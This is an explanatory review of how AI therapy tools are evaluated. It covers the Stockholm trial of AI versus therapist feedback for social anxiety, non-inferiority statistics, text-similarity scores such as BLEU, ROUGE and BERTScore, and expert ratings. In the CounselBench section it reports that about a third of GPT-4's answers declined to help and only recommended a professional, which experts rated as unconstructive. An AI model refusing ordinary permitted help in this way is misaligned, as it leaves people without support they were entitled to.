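Each difference in brackets comes from only half of the participants, so the interaction estimate is much less precise than the estimate for the label alone. It was −0.3 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 9.3, about twice as wide as the label's. The trial could have missed a large interaction in either direction.

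These results are weaker evidence about expectations than they first appear, because the label moved beliefs by only 20 points on a 100-point scale. If symptoms change in proportion to belief, going from certainty about an AI to certainty about a human would have five times the effect of the label. The interval for that larger effect would extend more than 20 SPIN points in each direction, which exceeds the improvement over the whole course. The trial shows that a label people had good reason to doubt made little difference, but not how patients would respond if their clinic told them, truthfully and without any warning about deception, that an AI would be writing to them.

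The participants may also have been unusually open to AI, because the recruitment material mentioned it. Even so, 49% said they would rather have feedback from a human, and only 13% preferred an AI. One explanation, which Hlynsson and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that patients in a course with weekly written messages may pay more attention to the content than to the sender.

### Reading the non-inferiority test

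The trial mainly tested whether AI feedback is non-inferior to human feedback, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022) explain in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* that this design suits a new treatment with some advantage other than efficacy. AI feedback could save therapists time, so a health service might accept slightly worse results. Hlynsson and colleagues set the margin at 3.32 SPIN points, which equals 0.30 standard deviations.

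After nine weeks, social anxiety was 1.15 points worse in the groups given AI feedback than in those given human feedback (standard error 2.41; 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse). The interval includes zero, so the difference was not statistically significant, but in a trial this small that is poor evidence that the two kinds of feedback are equally good.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, and the researchers have to rule that out. They succeed if

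estimated shortfall + 1.96 × standard error < margin

In Stockholm the left side was 1.15 + 1.96 × 2.41, or about 5.9, which is above 3.32, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. AI feedback might be slightly better than human feedback, or worse by more than the researchers were willing to accept.

A treatment can also be significantly worse and non-inferior at the same time. If the standard error had been 0.5, the interval around the same 1.15-point shortfall would have run from about 0.2 to 2.1. The AI feedback would then have been significantly worse, but by an amount the researchers had decided to tolerate.

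Hlynsson and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability for each possible size of the difference. There was a 79% probability that the difference was within the margin of 3.32 points, about 17% that AI feedback was worse by more than that, and about 4% that it was better by more than that. The probability that AI feedback is not worse by more than the margin is therefore about 83%. This is encouraging, but below the roughly 97.5% that corresponds to the standard for their main test.

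With the same estimated shortfall, the trial would have needed a standard error of (3.32 − 1.15) / 1.96, or about 1.1, to pass. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of information, so going from 2.41 to 1.1 takes (2.41 / 1.1)², or nearly five times as much information. Completing the trial as planned would not have been enough. Giving feedback to the planned 320 people instead of 176, with the same dropout rate, would have reduced the standard error only to about 1.8. The upper end of the interval would then have been about 4.7, still above the margin of 3.32.

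The trial would probably have been inconclusive even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. Hlynsson and colleagues estimate that, with their sample, the main test had a 50% to 60% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority if it is true. But with a standard error of 2.41 and no true difference, that chance is only about 28%.

### How large a loss is acceptable?

The result of such a test depends heavily on the margin. Regulators recommend basing the margin on past evidence of how well the established treatment works, mainly against placebo, according to *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*. If human therapy lowers scores by 5 points and the margin is 6, a treatment that does nothing could qualify as non-inferior.

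Patients in both conditions of the Stockholm trial took the same course, so the established treatment is human feedback. In the registry entry, the researchers predicted that feedback would add 0.46 standard deviations to the effect of self-help, or about 5.1 SPIN points. Their non-inferiority margin of 0.30 is about two thirds of that, so AI feedback could lose most of the expected benefit of human feedback and still count as non-inferior. Comparing the margin with the 13.6-point effect of the whole course makes it look stricter than it is.

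Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see results. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* warns that someone who sets it afterwards can get essentially any result they want. The Stockholm researchers describe their margin as pre-specified, and they had ethics approval in March 2025. But they registered the trial on 9 April 2026, seven months after the first participant enrolled, when many participants would have finished treatment. Readers therefore can't use the registry to confirm when the researchers chose the margin.

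The late registration gives little reason to distrust the main result. To make AI feedback look non-inferior, the researchers would have needed a margin above 5.91 points, or about 0.53 standard deviations, but they reported that the trial failed to show non-inferiority. The late registration matters more for the many secondary analyses, because readers cannot check which ones the researchers planned before seeing the data.

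### Did the feedback add anything?

If personal feedback adds nothing to the course, patients who received the same message from the AI every week ("Thank you for your homework, keep going") would have done as well as patients with a human therapist, and a large enough trial would have shown the message to be non-inferior. As *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* explains for drugs, a finding of non-inferiority can mean that both treatments work or that neither does.

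To tell these apart, a trial needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Researchers can check for it by including a group that does not receive the treatment. The Stockholm trial had two such groups, and comparisons with each lead to different conclusions.

| Comparison after nine weeks | Difference on the SPIN (95% interval) | Effect size |
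|---|---|---|
| Any version of the course, compared with waiting | 13.64 points better (9.31 to 17.96 better) | 1.23 |
| Course with feedback, compared with the course alone | 0.96 points worse (4.69 better to 6.60 worse) | 0.09 |

The first comparison is good evidence that the course worked, but it does not show that the feedback helped, because people who took the course without feedback improved just as much. The average final score was 24.4 without feedback and 26.2 with it. The AI and the therapists may have produced similar results because neither added much to the book and its exercises.

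The trial could have missed a benefit from feedback, because the self-help group was small and only 20 of its 44 members gave a final score. The interval still allows for a benefit of 4.7 points, slightly less than the 5.1 the researchers had expected. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of earlier trials, found that digital mental health programmes work better with human guidance than without it. Feedback may also make people less likely to drop out, since 55% of those who received it answered the final questionnaire, compared with 45% in self-help. If the self-help members who struggled were the most likely to drop out, the remaining 20 scores would make self-help look more effective than it was.

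The reply shows that feedback may have helped these patients but gives no evidence that it did. Without that evidence, readers cannot treat the AI's similar results as a success. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that assay sensitivity for the comparison between AI and human feedback remains uncertain.

### Missing scores and an early stop

Only 48 of the 88 people who received AI feedback, and 48 of the 88 who received human feedback, gave a final SPIN score. Among them, the AI groups averaged 28.2 and the human groups 24.2. After adjustment for starting scores, the gap was 3.12 points, nearly three times the main estimate of 1.15, with an interval from 1.2 points in the AI's favour to 7.5 in the therapists'.

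The main estimate is smaller because its statistical model also uses the weekly scores of people who later dropped out. Including those scores is usually better than ignoring them, but nobody knows how the 80 people without a final score were doing. Both estimates favour the human therapists, but neither is statistically significant.

The stated interval may also be too narrow. Some therapists get better results than others, so patients who share a therapist tend to have more similar outcomes than patients who don't. Thirteen therapists, with uneven caseloads, treated all 88 people in the human groups. Hlynsson and colleagues had too few data to account reliably for differences between therapists, so they left them out of the model.

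The researchers planned to enrol 480 people but stopped at 263. Their registry entry from April 2026 still listed the end of May as the expected end of recruitment, but they report screening nobody after April. They do not explain why they stopped. Stopping for a practical reason, such as a shortage of volunteers or therapists, would only make the estimate less precise, but stopping because of the early results could bias it.

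### Negative effects

At the end of treatment, participants reported an average of 4.1 negative effects from a checklist of 20. The most common was more anxiety (47%), followed by more unpleasant feelings (45%), the return of painful memories (44%) and more stress (43%). Some of this is expected in a course that asks people to face situations they fear. Eleven participants, about 10% of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts. The researchers recorded no serious adverse events that they attributed to the treatment.

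People who received AI feedback reported 4.4 negative effects on average, compared with 3.7 for those who received human feedback. The difference was not significant, and its interval ran from 0.6 fewer effects with AI to 2.0 more. The stated author made no significant difference either. In their abstract, Hlynsson and colleagues describe the AI feedback as working "without greater harm", but the trial could have missed an increase of one or two negative effects per person. People who left because the treatment upset them would also be missing from these figures.

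The results for depression and general anxiety are more reassuring. Participants scored 0.49 points worse on the PHQ-9 with AI feedback than with human feedback (interval from 0.99 better to 1.97 worse), and 0.31 points worse on the GAD-7 (1.16 better to 1.78 worse). Even at the unfavourable ends of these intervals, the differences are no larger than the smallest changes patients tend to notice. But the researchers set no margin for either questionnaire, and this analysis covers only the 95 people who completed them.

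### The headlines

Stockholm University announced the trial under a headline that social anxiety "improved almost equally regardless of who provided the support". The headline fairly describes the main estimate of 1.15 points but omits its uncertainty. The university also gives average final scores of about 28 with AI and about 26 with a therapist, a gap of 2 points. The paper's average for the therapists is 24.2, which makes the observed gap about 4 points, and 26.2 is the average across all four feedback groups.

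The trial does not support the headline of Delaryd's article, "AI made patients with social anxiety feel better" (translated). People who took the course without any feedback improved at least as much, so as far as the trial can show, the improvement came from the course. Her article mentions this group but does not report its results.

Carlbring said in the university's announcement that the study had not shown that AI can replace psychologists. He said a larger study would test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent. He has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback. He and Gerhard Andersson also edit the journal that published the trial, though another editor handled the paper.

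The trial's main test was inconclusive, so it did not show that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback, and the patients who expected more from a human could still be right. The trial therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion, which Carlbring also suggested, that the barrier to using AI in therapy may lie more in people's expectations than in how well the treatment works.

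## Scores for similarity to a human counsellor's reply

Trials like the one in Stockholm take months, so developers who adjust a model every few days cannot run one for each version. They can instead use software to compare the model's replies with replies that human counsellors have already written, which takes seconds.

### From a conversation to a score

Researchers take records of real counselling conversations and cut each one off just before one of the counsellor's messages. They give the model everything up to that point and have it write the next message. Software scores how closely the model's message (the candidate) matches the counsellor's (the reference), and the researchers average the scores over hundreds or thousands of messages.

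The usual scores are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, none of which comes from counselling research. BLEU comes from machine translation. ROUGE measures the quality of a computer-generated summary by comparing it with summaries that people wrote (*ROUGE*, 2004). Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "last night" is a 2-gram.

BLEU is mainly a measure of precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference:

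BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

Here pₙ is the precision for n-grams of length n, and N is the longest length counted, usually 4. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a word doesn't help. The weights wₙ add up to 1 and are normally equal. With four equal weights, the exponential is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a model from scoring well by writing only a few safe words. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and candidate.

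ROUGE also takes recall into account, which is the share of the reference that reappears in the candidate:

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L instead uses the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. It divides that length by the number of words in each text.

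### Two replies to one message

Suppose a client writes, "I haven't told anyone how bad things are. Last night was the worst yet," and the counsellor answers, "It sounds like you have been carrying this alone. What was last night like?"

One model's reply is "It sounds like you have been carrying this well. What was last night like?" This keeps 13 of the counsellor's 14 words but tells someone in distress that she is coping. Another model's reply is "I'm glad you told me. When did it start feeling this heavy?" This reply is sound, because it welcomes what she has said and invites her to go on, but only 3 of its 12 words ("you", "it" and "this") are in the counsellor's reply.

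| Score (0 to 1, ignoring capitals and punctuation) | "… carrying this well …" | "I'm glad you told me …" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.85 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.93 | 0.15 |

The changed word in the first reply prevents a match for one of 14 single words, two of 13 pairs, three of 12 triples and four of 11 runs of four. The precisions are therefore 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11. Their product is 0.375, and its fourth root is 0.78. The second reply shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference, so p₂ and the whole product are zero. (Some versions of BLEU add a small amount to each count to avoid this.) The second reply's ROUGE-L score is lower than its ROUGE-1 score because "it" and "you" come in the opposite order in the reference, so only two words match in order.

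### Comparing meanings instead of words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a score meant to handle paraphrases better than BLEU does. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", they note, BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their method uses BERT, a language model, to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. For example, "like" gets different numbers in "it sounds like" and "what was last night like".

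Let x₁ to x_m be the embeddings of the m tokens in the reference, and y₁ to y_k those of the k tokens in the candidate. Then

recall = (1/m) × sum over i of [the largest value of xᵢ · yⱼ over all j]

precision = (1/k) × sum over j of [the largest value of xᵢ · yⱼ over all i]

The product xᵢ · yⱼ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For recall, the software finds the best match in the candidate for each token in the reference and averages those similarities. For precision, it finds the best match in the reference for each token in the candidate and averages those. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

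An embedding score would rate the "I'm glad you told me" reply higher than BLEU does, because "heavy" is related to "carrying" and "when did" to "what was". But the "carrying this well" reply would probably still get the higher score. If its 13 unchanged words matched almost perfectly and "well" matched "alone" at 0.5, its recall would be about 13.5/14, or 0.96. Even if "well" and "alone" had a similarity of zero, recall would be about 0.93.

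Words with opposite meanings are unlikely to have a similarity near zero, because they tend to occur in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives the example of "happiness" and "anger", whose embeddings are so close that BERTScore may not penalise swapping them. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), getting an emotionally critical word wrong lowered a translation's score no more than getting any other word wrong. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews research which found that scores also stay relatively high when a sentence is negated. A chatbot that says "it was your fault" may therefore score relatively high against a counsellor's "it was not your fault", although the difference matters greatly in counselling.

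Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found that BERTScore detects differences in important content words but is less sensitive to small errors when the text being scored otherwise resembles the reference. This is a particular problem for models that have learned to imitate counsellors, because their replies will resemble a counsellor's in style even when they contain mistakes.

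Users can give rare words more weight, so that "alone" counts for more than "it". Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation. It would not help much here if the embeddings of "alone" and "well" are similar.

BERTScore values also look higher than they are. In practice, even unrelated sentences get a fairly high score, so most results fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the score with a baseline b, the average for a million pairs of random sentences:

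rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50 after rescaling. A raw score of 0.90 does not mean that the model's reply is 90% as good as the counsellor's, though readers may interpret it that way.

### How well the scores track human judgment elsewhere

Good evidence supports using these scores to evaluate machine translation. Zhang and colleagues compared them with human ratings of systems that translate into English from seven languages. For six of the languages, both BLEU and BERTScore correlated with the human ratings of whole systems at 0.97 or higher. The exception was Turkish, which had only five systems to compare.

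The scores were much less reliable for single sentences. When people preferred one translation to another, BERTScore gave the preferred one a higher score in about 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the language, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels out many of these errors, so a score can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single reply, such as one sent to a client in crisis.

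Averaging doesn't help if the errors all go in the same direction, as they may when a task has many good answers. Captioning is such a task, since people can describe the same picture in many ways. Across 12 captioning systems, the correlation between BLEU and the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's was about zero (−0.02), and for ROUGE-L it was 0.09. BERTScore's recall reached 0.89, but its F1, the version that researchers usually report, reached only 0.32. BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 did this poorly even with about five reference captions per picture. A counselling record normally contains only one reply to each message, and counsellors have far more freedom in what they say than someone describing a photograph.

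### What a similarity score leaves out

The counsellor in the example could also have asked whether the client was safe, said nothing about last night, or only thanked her for writing. A question about suicidal thoughts might have been the best reply, but it would have scored close to zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, a survey of AI in psychology, warn that BLEU may miss therapeutic effectiveness for this reason. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, add that embedding scores can overlook negations, numbers and names. They also find neither kind of score adequate for many of the longer texts that language models produce.

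Researchers could reduce this problem by asking several counsellors to answer each message and counting only the closest match. They could also score one counsellor's replies against another's. If two good counsellors' replies typically have a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 against each other, a model that scores 0.23 matches a counsellor's replies about as closely as another counsellor would. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 0.23 is a good result.

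The reference is one counsellor's reply and may be mediocre, but the scoring software treats it as the right answer. An exact copy gets the highest possible score and a better reply loses points for being different, so a similarity test can never show that a chatbot is better than the counsellor it is compared with.

Therapy also depends on what happens across messages and weeks. In a similarity test, the model writes a single reply in a conversation that a human has conducted up to that point, so it never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier replies. A therapist treating social anxiety may agree on an exposure exercise with a patient in the third week, learn in the fourth that the patient avoided it, and adjust the plan. A model could write a plausible version of each message without being able to keep such a plan going.

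Rare but dangerous replies have almost no effect on an average similarity score. Suppose a model writes 3,000 replies with an average ROUGE-1 of 0.23, and three of them encourage self-harm. Even if all three scored zero, they would lower the average by only about 0.0002, and they would probably score above zero because they would share common words with the human counsellor's replies.

The main limitation of a similarity test is that it does not measure patients' outcomes. At best, it shows that a model writes what a counsellor would have written, which helps patients only as much as the counsellor's message would have. A model that reproduced the Stockholm therapists' messages word for word would get a perfect score, although the trial gave no evidence that those messages added any benefit to the course.

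### CARE

*CARE* (Astrin, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used all three scores to test a system that suggests replies to volunteers at Sahar, a suicide-prevention chat line in Hebrew and Arabic that handles more than 50,000 chats a year. Volunteers on such lines often have to hold several conversations at once. The volunteer decides what to send, so testing the system one message at a time is closer to its intended use than it would be for a chatbot that works alone.

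The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, by training it further on 800 chats in each language. They tested it on another 200 chats per language, which gave about 3,000 counsellor messages in each language for comparison. They also tested the original Gemma and two other general models, with the same instructions to be supportive.

| Similarity to Sahar's counsellors | Hebrew, original Gemma | Hebrew, CARE | Arabic, original Gemma | Arabic, CARE |
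|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 1.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.4 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

BERTScore rose as well, and CARE beat all three general models on every similarity score. Astrin and colleagues describe CARE's Hebrew BLEU score as six times the average of the general models, but it is about 4.6 times by their own figures.

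The scores are good evidence that fine-tuning made the model write more like Sahar's volunteers. This is expected, since CARE was trained on 800 of their chats and the other models were trained on none. The P values, which were close to zero, show only that the increase in similarity is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the increase may come from stock phrases. In Arabic, CARE's ROUGE-2 score is almost three quarters of its ROUGE-1 score, so when CARE used the same words as the counsellor, it often used them in the same order. Standard greetings and closing lines would produce this pattern. Learning such lines raises a model's similarity score a lot but does little to help a client. Astrin and colleagues do not report separate scores for these messages, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

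The researchers used only chats rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness as references, and they describe this as selecting for "documented clinical success". But the ratings came from the counsellors who had conducted the chats, and a counsellor may know that a chat ended calmly without knowing how the person felt the next morning.

Astrin and colleagues also introduced a score that compares strategies and ignores wording. A classifier labels each message as a reflection, a prompt to say more, a suggestion or neutral, and the score is the share of messages for which the model and the counsellor get the same label. CARE scored 0.53 in Hebrew and 0.74 in Arabic, significantly higher than the general models. This is better than comparing words, because a good paraphrase keeps its label. But "carrying this well" would probably get the same label as "carrying this alone", since both are phrased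 as reflections.

The labels are also imprecise. The researchers trained the classifiers on labels from the original Gemma, the same model they fine-tuned to make CARE. When they checked Gemma's labels against a psychologist's, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 78% for prompts but only 49% for suggestions. Mistakes probably matter most in suggestions, which tell a suicidal person what to do next.

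In the paper's example replies, the original Gemma recommended contacting a mental health professional, which Astrin and colleagues consider detached. CARE acknowledged how helpless the person felt about social anxiety and asked, "Can you think of one thing that will make you happy now?" Many readers will find CARE's reply warmer, but some people in crisis need to be told to contact a professional.

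Astrin and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that "text similarity does not substitute for clinical effectiveness" and that their scores cannot replace expert review of clinical safety. They call for ratings by practising counsellors as the next step.

### coTherapist

Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026), in *coTherapist*, collected expert ratings alongside similarity scores. Their system assists clinicians and uses a very small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It looks up passages in therapy manuals, drafts an answer, critiques the draft and revises it. Its answers were scored against reference answers to 100 questions that a clinical psychologist had put together. A therapist might ask a colleague questions like these, so the scores measure agreement with an expert's answers, not with a counsellor's replies to clients.

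The most useful comparison is with TG-RAG, an earlier version that looks up passages but lacks the planning and self-criticism. Five licensed clinical psychologists and fifteen psychology students scored answers from both versions without knowing which version had produced each answer.

| | TG-RAG | coTherapist |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BERTScore | 0.897 | 0.901 |
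| Accuracy (expert rating, 1 to 5) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Safety and trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Raters scored coTherapist twice as high for accuracy, but its BERTScore rose by just 0.004 and its ROUGE-L fell. A developer who looked only at the similarity scores would have concluded that the extra steps made hardly any difference.

Adhikary and colleagues describe the ratings as consistent with the automatic scores, but the two mostly agree only in the direction of the differences, not in their size. Elsewhere they write that automatic metrics "fail to capture the relational, empathic, and reasoning qualities" that psychotherapy needs. The comparison is limited because the raters also saw answers to some questions outside the set of 100, and three quarters of the raters were still students. But if a similarity score can miss a difference this obvious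 to readers, it could easily miss one that matters to patients.

### When similarity rises and judged quality does not

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, found the opposite pattern in general medical dialogue. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,000 conversations between patients and doctors. On 84 test conversations, every similarity score rose significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.18 to 0.22 and BLEU rose from 0.003 to 0.022. The researchers report the BLEU change as a 549% improvement, but 0.022 is still very low.

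They then had GPT-4 rate both models' answers to 20 questions. It gave the original model slightly higher marks on all four criteria, including accuracy (2.80 against 2.65 out of 5) and helpfulness (3.25 against 3.15). None of these differences was close to statistical significance.

Sun and colleagues call this a "profound disagreement", which is too strong because, with only 20 questions, the judge could have missed a real improvement. The fine-tuned model may have been a little better, a little worse or much the same. The results do show that similarity can increase by a large percentage without a detectable improvement in judged quality.

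The study is weak evidence about therapy chatbots for other reasons too. Llama 2 was far less capable than current models, and most of the questions a doctor gets have a narrower range of good answers than a message to a counsellor. The references came from conversations generated by ChatGPT, not from doctors, according to the methods section, although the abstract mentions authentic transcripts. The similarity scores therefore measured how closely one language model imitated another, and a language model also judged the results. Sun and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace review by medical experts.

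In counselling, too, fine-tuning trains a model to predict the words in its training examples, and BLEU and ROUGE count matching words in similar examples. A higher score therefore mostly shows that the training worked as designed, and is not independent evidence that the examples were worth imitating.

### What the scores are good for

Similarity scores can still help developers detect technical problems, even if they are a weak measure of how good a reply is. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a chat line's conversations and its replies do not become more similar to the counsellors', something has probably gone wrong with the data or the training. A sudden drop in similarity after a software update is also worth investigating.

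Similarity scores are also quick to compute. On a graphics card that was already modest when Zhang and colleagues published their paper, BERTScore took 15.6 seconds to score 2,998 sentences and BLEU took 5.4. The same texts and settings give the same score every time, whereas human raters disagree with one another and get tired. Developers can therefore test every version of a model and compare the results with those from months earlier.

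Similarity scores also help protect privacy, because they can be calculated on a local computer and no additional person has to read the chats. Sahar's rules did not allow the CARE researchers to send crisis chats to outside companies, so they could not use the strongest commercial models.

None of this shows that the scores measure counselling quality. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models in online counselling, notes that all three scores often miss the nuances of mental health language, and treats human evaluation as the gold standard. To show that the scores do measure quality, researchers would have to score many counselling replies for similarity, have experts rate the same replies without seeing the scores, and check whether replies with higher scores also get higher ratings. Stronger evidence would be that clients who receive higher-scoring replies improve more.

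*Beyond Empathy* (2025) compares an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with clinically trained experts. Both rated the same 500 counselling cases, and their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.605, where 1 would mean that they put the cases in exactly the same order. Neither Astrin and colleagues nor Adhikary and colleagues report such a correlation between expert ratings and BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore, and neither team measured client outcomes. Experts rated coTherapist and TG-RAG very differently even though the two systems had almost the same BERTScore, which suggests that the correlation could be weak, but two systems are far too few to estimate it.

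## Ratings of replies and sessions by experts, lay readers and language models

Experts who read the answers of coTherapist and its predecessor saw a large difference that did not show up in their BERTScores. Raters don't need a reference reply, and they can judge what a message would mean to the client. But ratings depend on who the rater is and how much of the therapy they read.

| Rater and material | What the rater has | What is missing |
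|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, single replies | A short description of a problem and one reply | Clinical training; the client's reaction |
| Clinicians, single replies | The same text, plus the training to spot clinical errors | The client's history; the client's reaction |
| Clinicians, whole sessions | A full transcript, including the client's side | Tone of voice; the weeks after the session |
| Language models, replies or dialogues | The text and a list of criteria | Anything outside the text; with a simulated client, there is no patient at all |

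### Lay readers and couples therapy

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, asked 830 American adults to judge replies to 18 short scenes from couples therapy. For each scene, participants read either a therapist's reply or one from ChatGPT, assigned at random. They rated the reply from 1 to 7 on five statements, including that it was caring and that a good therapist would say it, and guessed who had written it.

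The 13 human experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT and had a month to write. They split into two groups, and each group chose the best of the other's replies. The research team also chose the best of several ChatGPT replies. ChatGPT's instructions defined five qualities of good therapy for it to optimise, and the questionnaire measured largely the same five. The therapists also knew what the comparison would cover, but a program can follow such a list more literally than a person.

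On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report this difference as an effect size of 1.63, which would require a standard deviation of about 1 point. But in their statistical model, the standard deviation is about 3 points even among ratings for the same scene and author, which would make the effect size about 0.5 at most.

Readers could hardly tell ChatGPT's replies from the therapists'. They attributed 56% of the therapists' replies and 49% of ChatGPT's to a therapist. However, their guesses were closely related to their ratings.

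| Average rating (5 to 35) | Reader guessed "therapist" | Reader guessed "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapists' replies | 28.8 | 22.7 |

Overall, replies that readers attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT, more than three times the gap between replies that therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. Hatch and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a dislike of ChatGPT in the role of therapist. But readers guessed the author after reading the reply, and those who liked it may have concluded that a human wrote it. The 5.7 points therefore do not measure the effect of believing that a human wrote the reply. To measure that effect, researchers have to assign the author labels themselves, as in the Stockholm trial.

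ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. A longer reply has room to acknowledge both partners and suggest a next step, so it looks more complete in writing. In a session, a therapist might do better to ask one question and wait for the answer.

Hatch and colleagues also used software to score how empathic the replies were. ChatGPT's advantage on these scores fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations after they adjusted for length and for the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and it was no longer reliably different from zero. However, they did not apply this adjustment to the readers' ratings, and they analysed only 36 replies.

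Length probably does not fully explain why AI texts get higher ratings. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which researchers chose human transcripts that resembled the AI texts in length, topic and complexity. Readers still found the AI texts more empathetic, until they learned that a machine had written them. The study used only three texts of each kind, so the result could depend on which ones the researchers chose.

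### Clinicians judging single replies

Clinicians can notice errors that a lay reader might take for good advice. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 American mental health professionals, most licensed and some still in training, to rate answers to 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists reply to anonymous posts. Each question had four answers, one from a therapist and three from language models, and five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source.

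| Average expert rating | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forum therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Contains medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

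The therapists ranked last on every measure, even though the models are now well out of date. This is good evidence that language models write better forum answers than these therapists did. It is much weaker evidence about therapy, because a forum post is an informal, one-off reply to a stranger. The therapists could not ask a question and hear the answer, which is much of what they do in a session.

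Li and colleagues had selected the most upvoted therapist answer to each question. Professionals rated these answers only 2.6 out of 5, which suggests that popular advice and clinically sound advice can differ.

A single quality score can also penalise caution. About a third of GPT-4's answers explicitly declined to help and recommended a professional. Among the GPT-4 answers they rated poorly, experts most often criticised unconstructive feedback (49%) and little personalisation (41%). A referral may be the safest reply and still seem unhelpful, so it makes sense to rate safety separately, as CounselBench does.

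### Scoring a whole session

Trainers and researchers have long assessed human therapists with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, also called the Cognitive Therapy Scale. A rater scores general skills, such as warmth and collaboration, and specific CBT skills, such as guiding the patient to question a belief. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The scores cover the whole session, so a chatbot gets little credit for a good opening if it then ignores what the client says.

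The most publicised study of this kind comes from Limbic, a company that sells AI tools to health services. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested software that wraps around a general language model. According to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, the software checks the user's messages for emotional states and safety concerns, guides the session through the stages of CBT, and revises the model's draft replies.

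One trial randomly assigned 227 participants to a live text session with a general-purpose language model, the same model with Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. Limbic's system scored 43% higher than the general models, and it also outscored the therapists. Participants' ratings of the therapeutic relationship did not differ significantly between the AI and the therapists.

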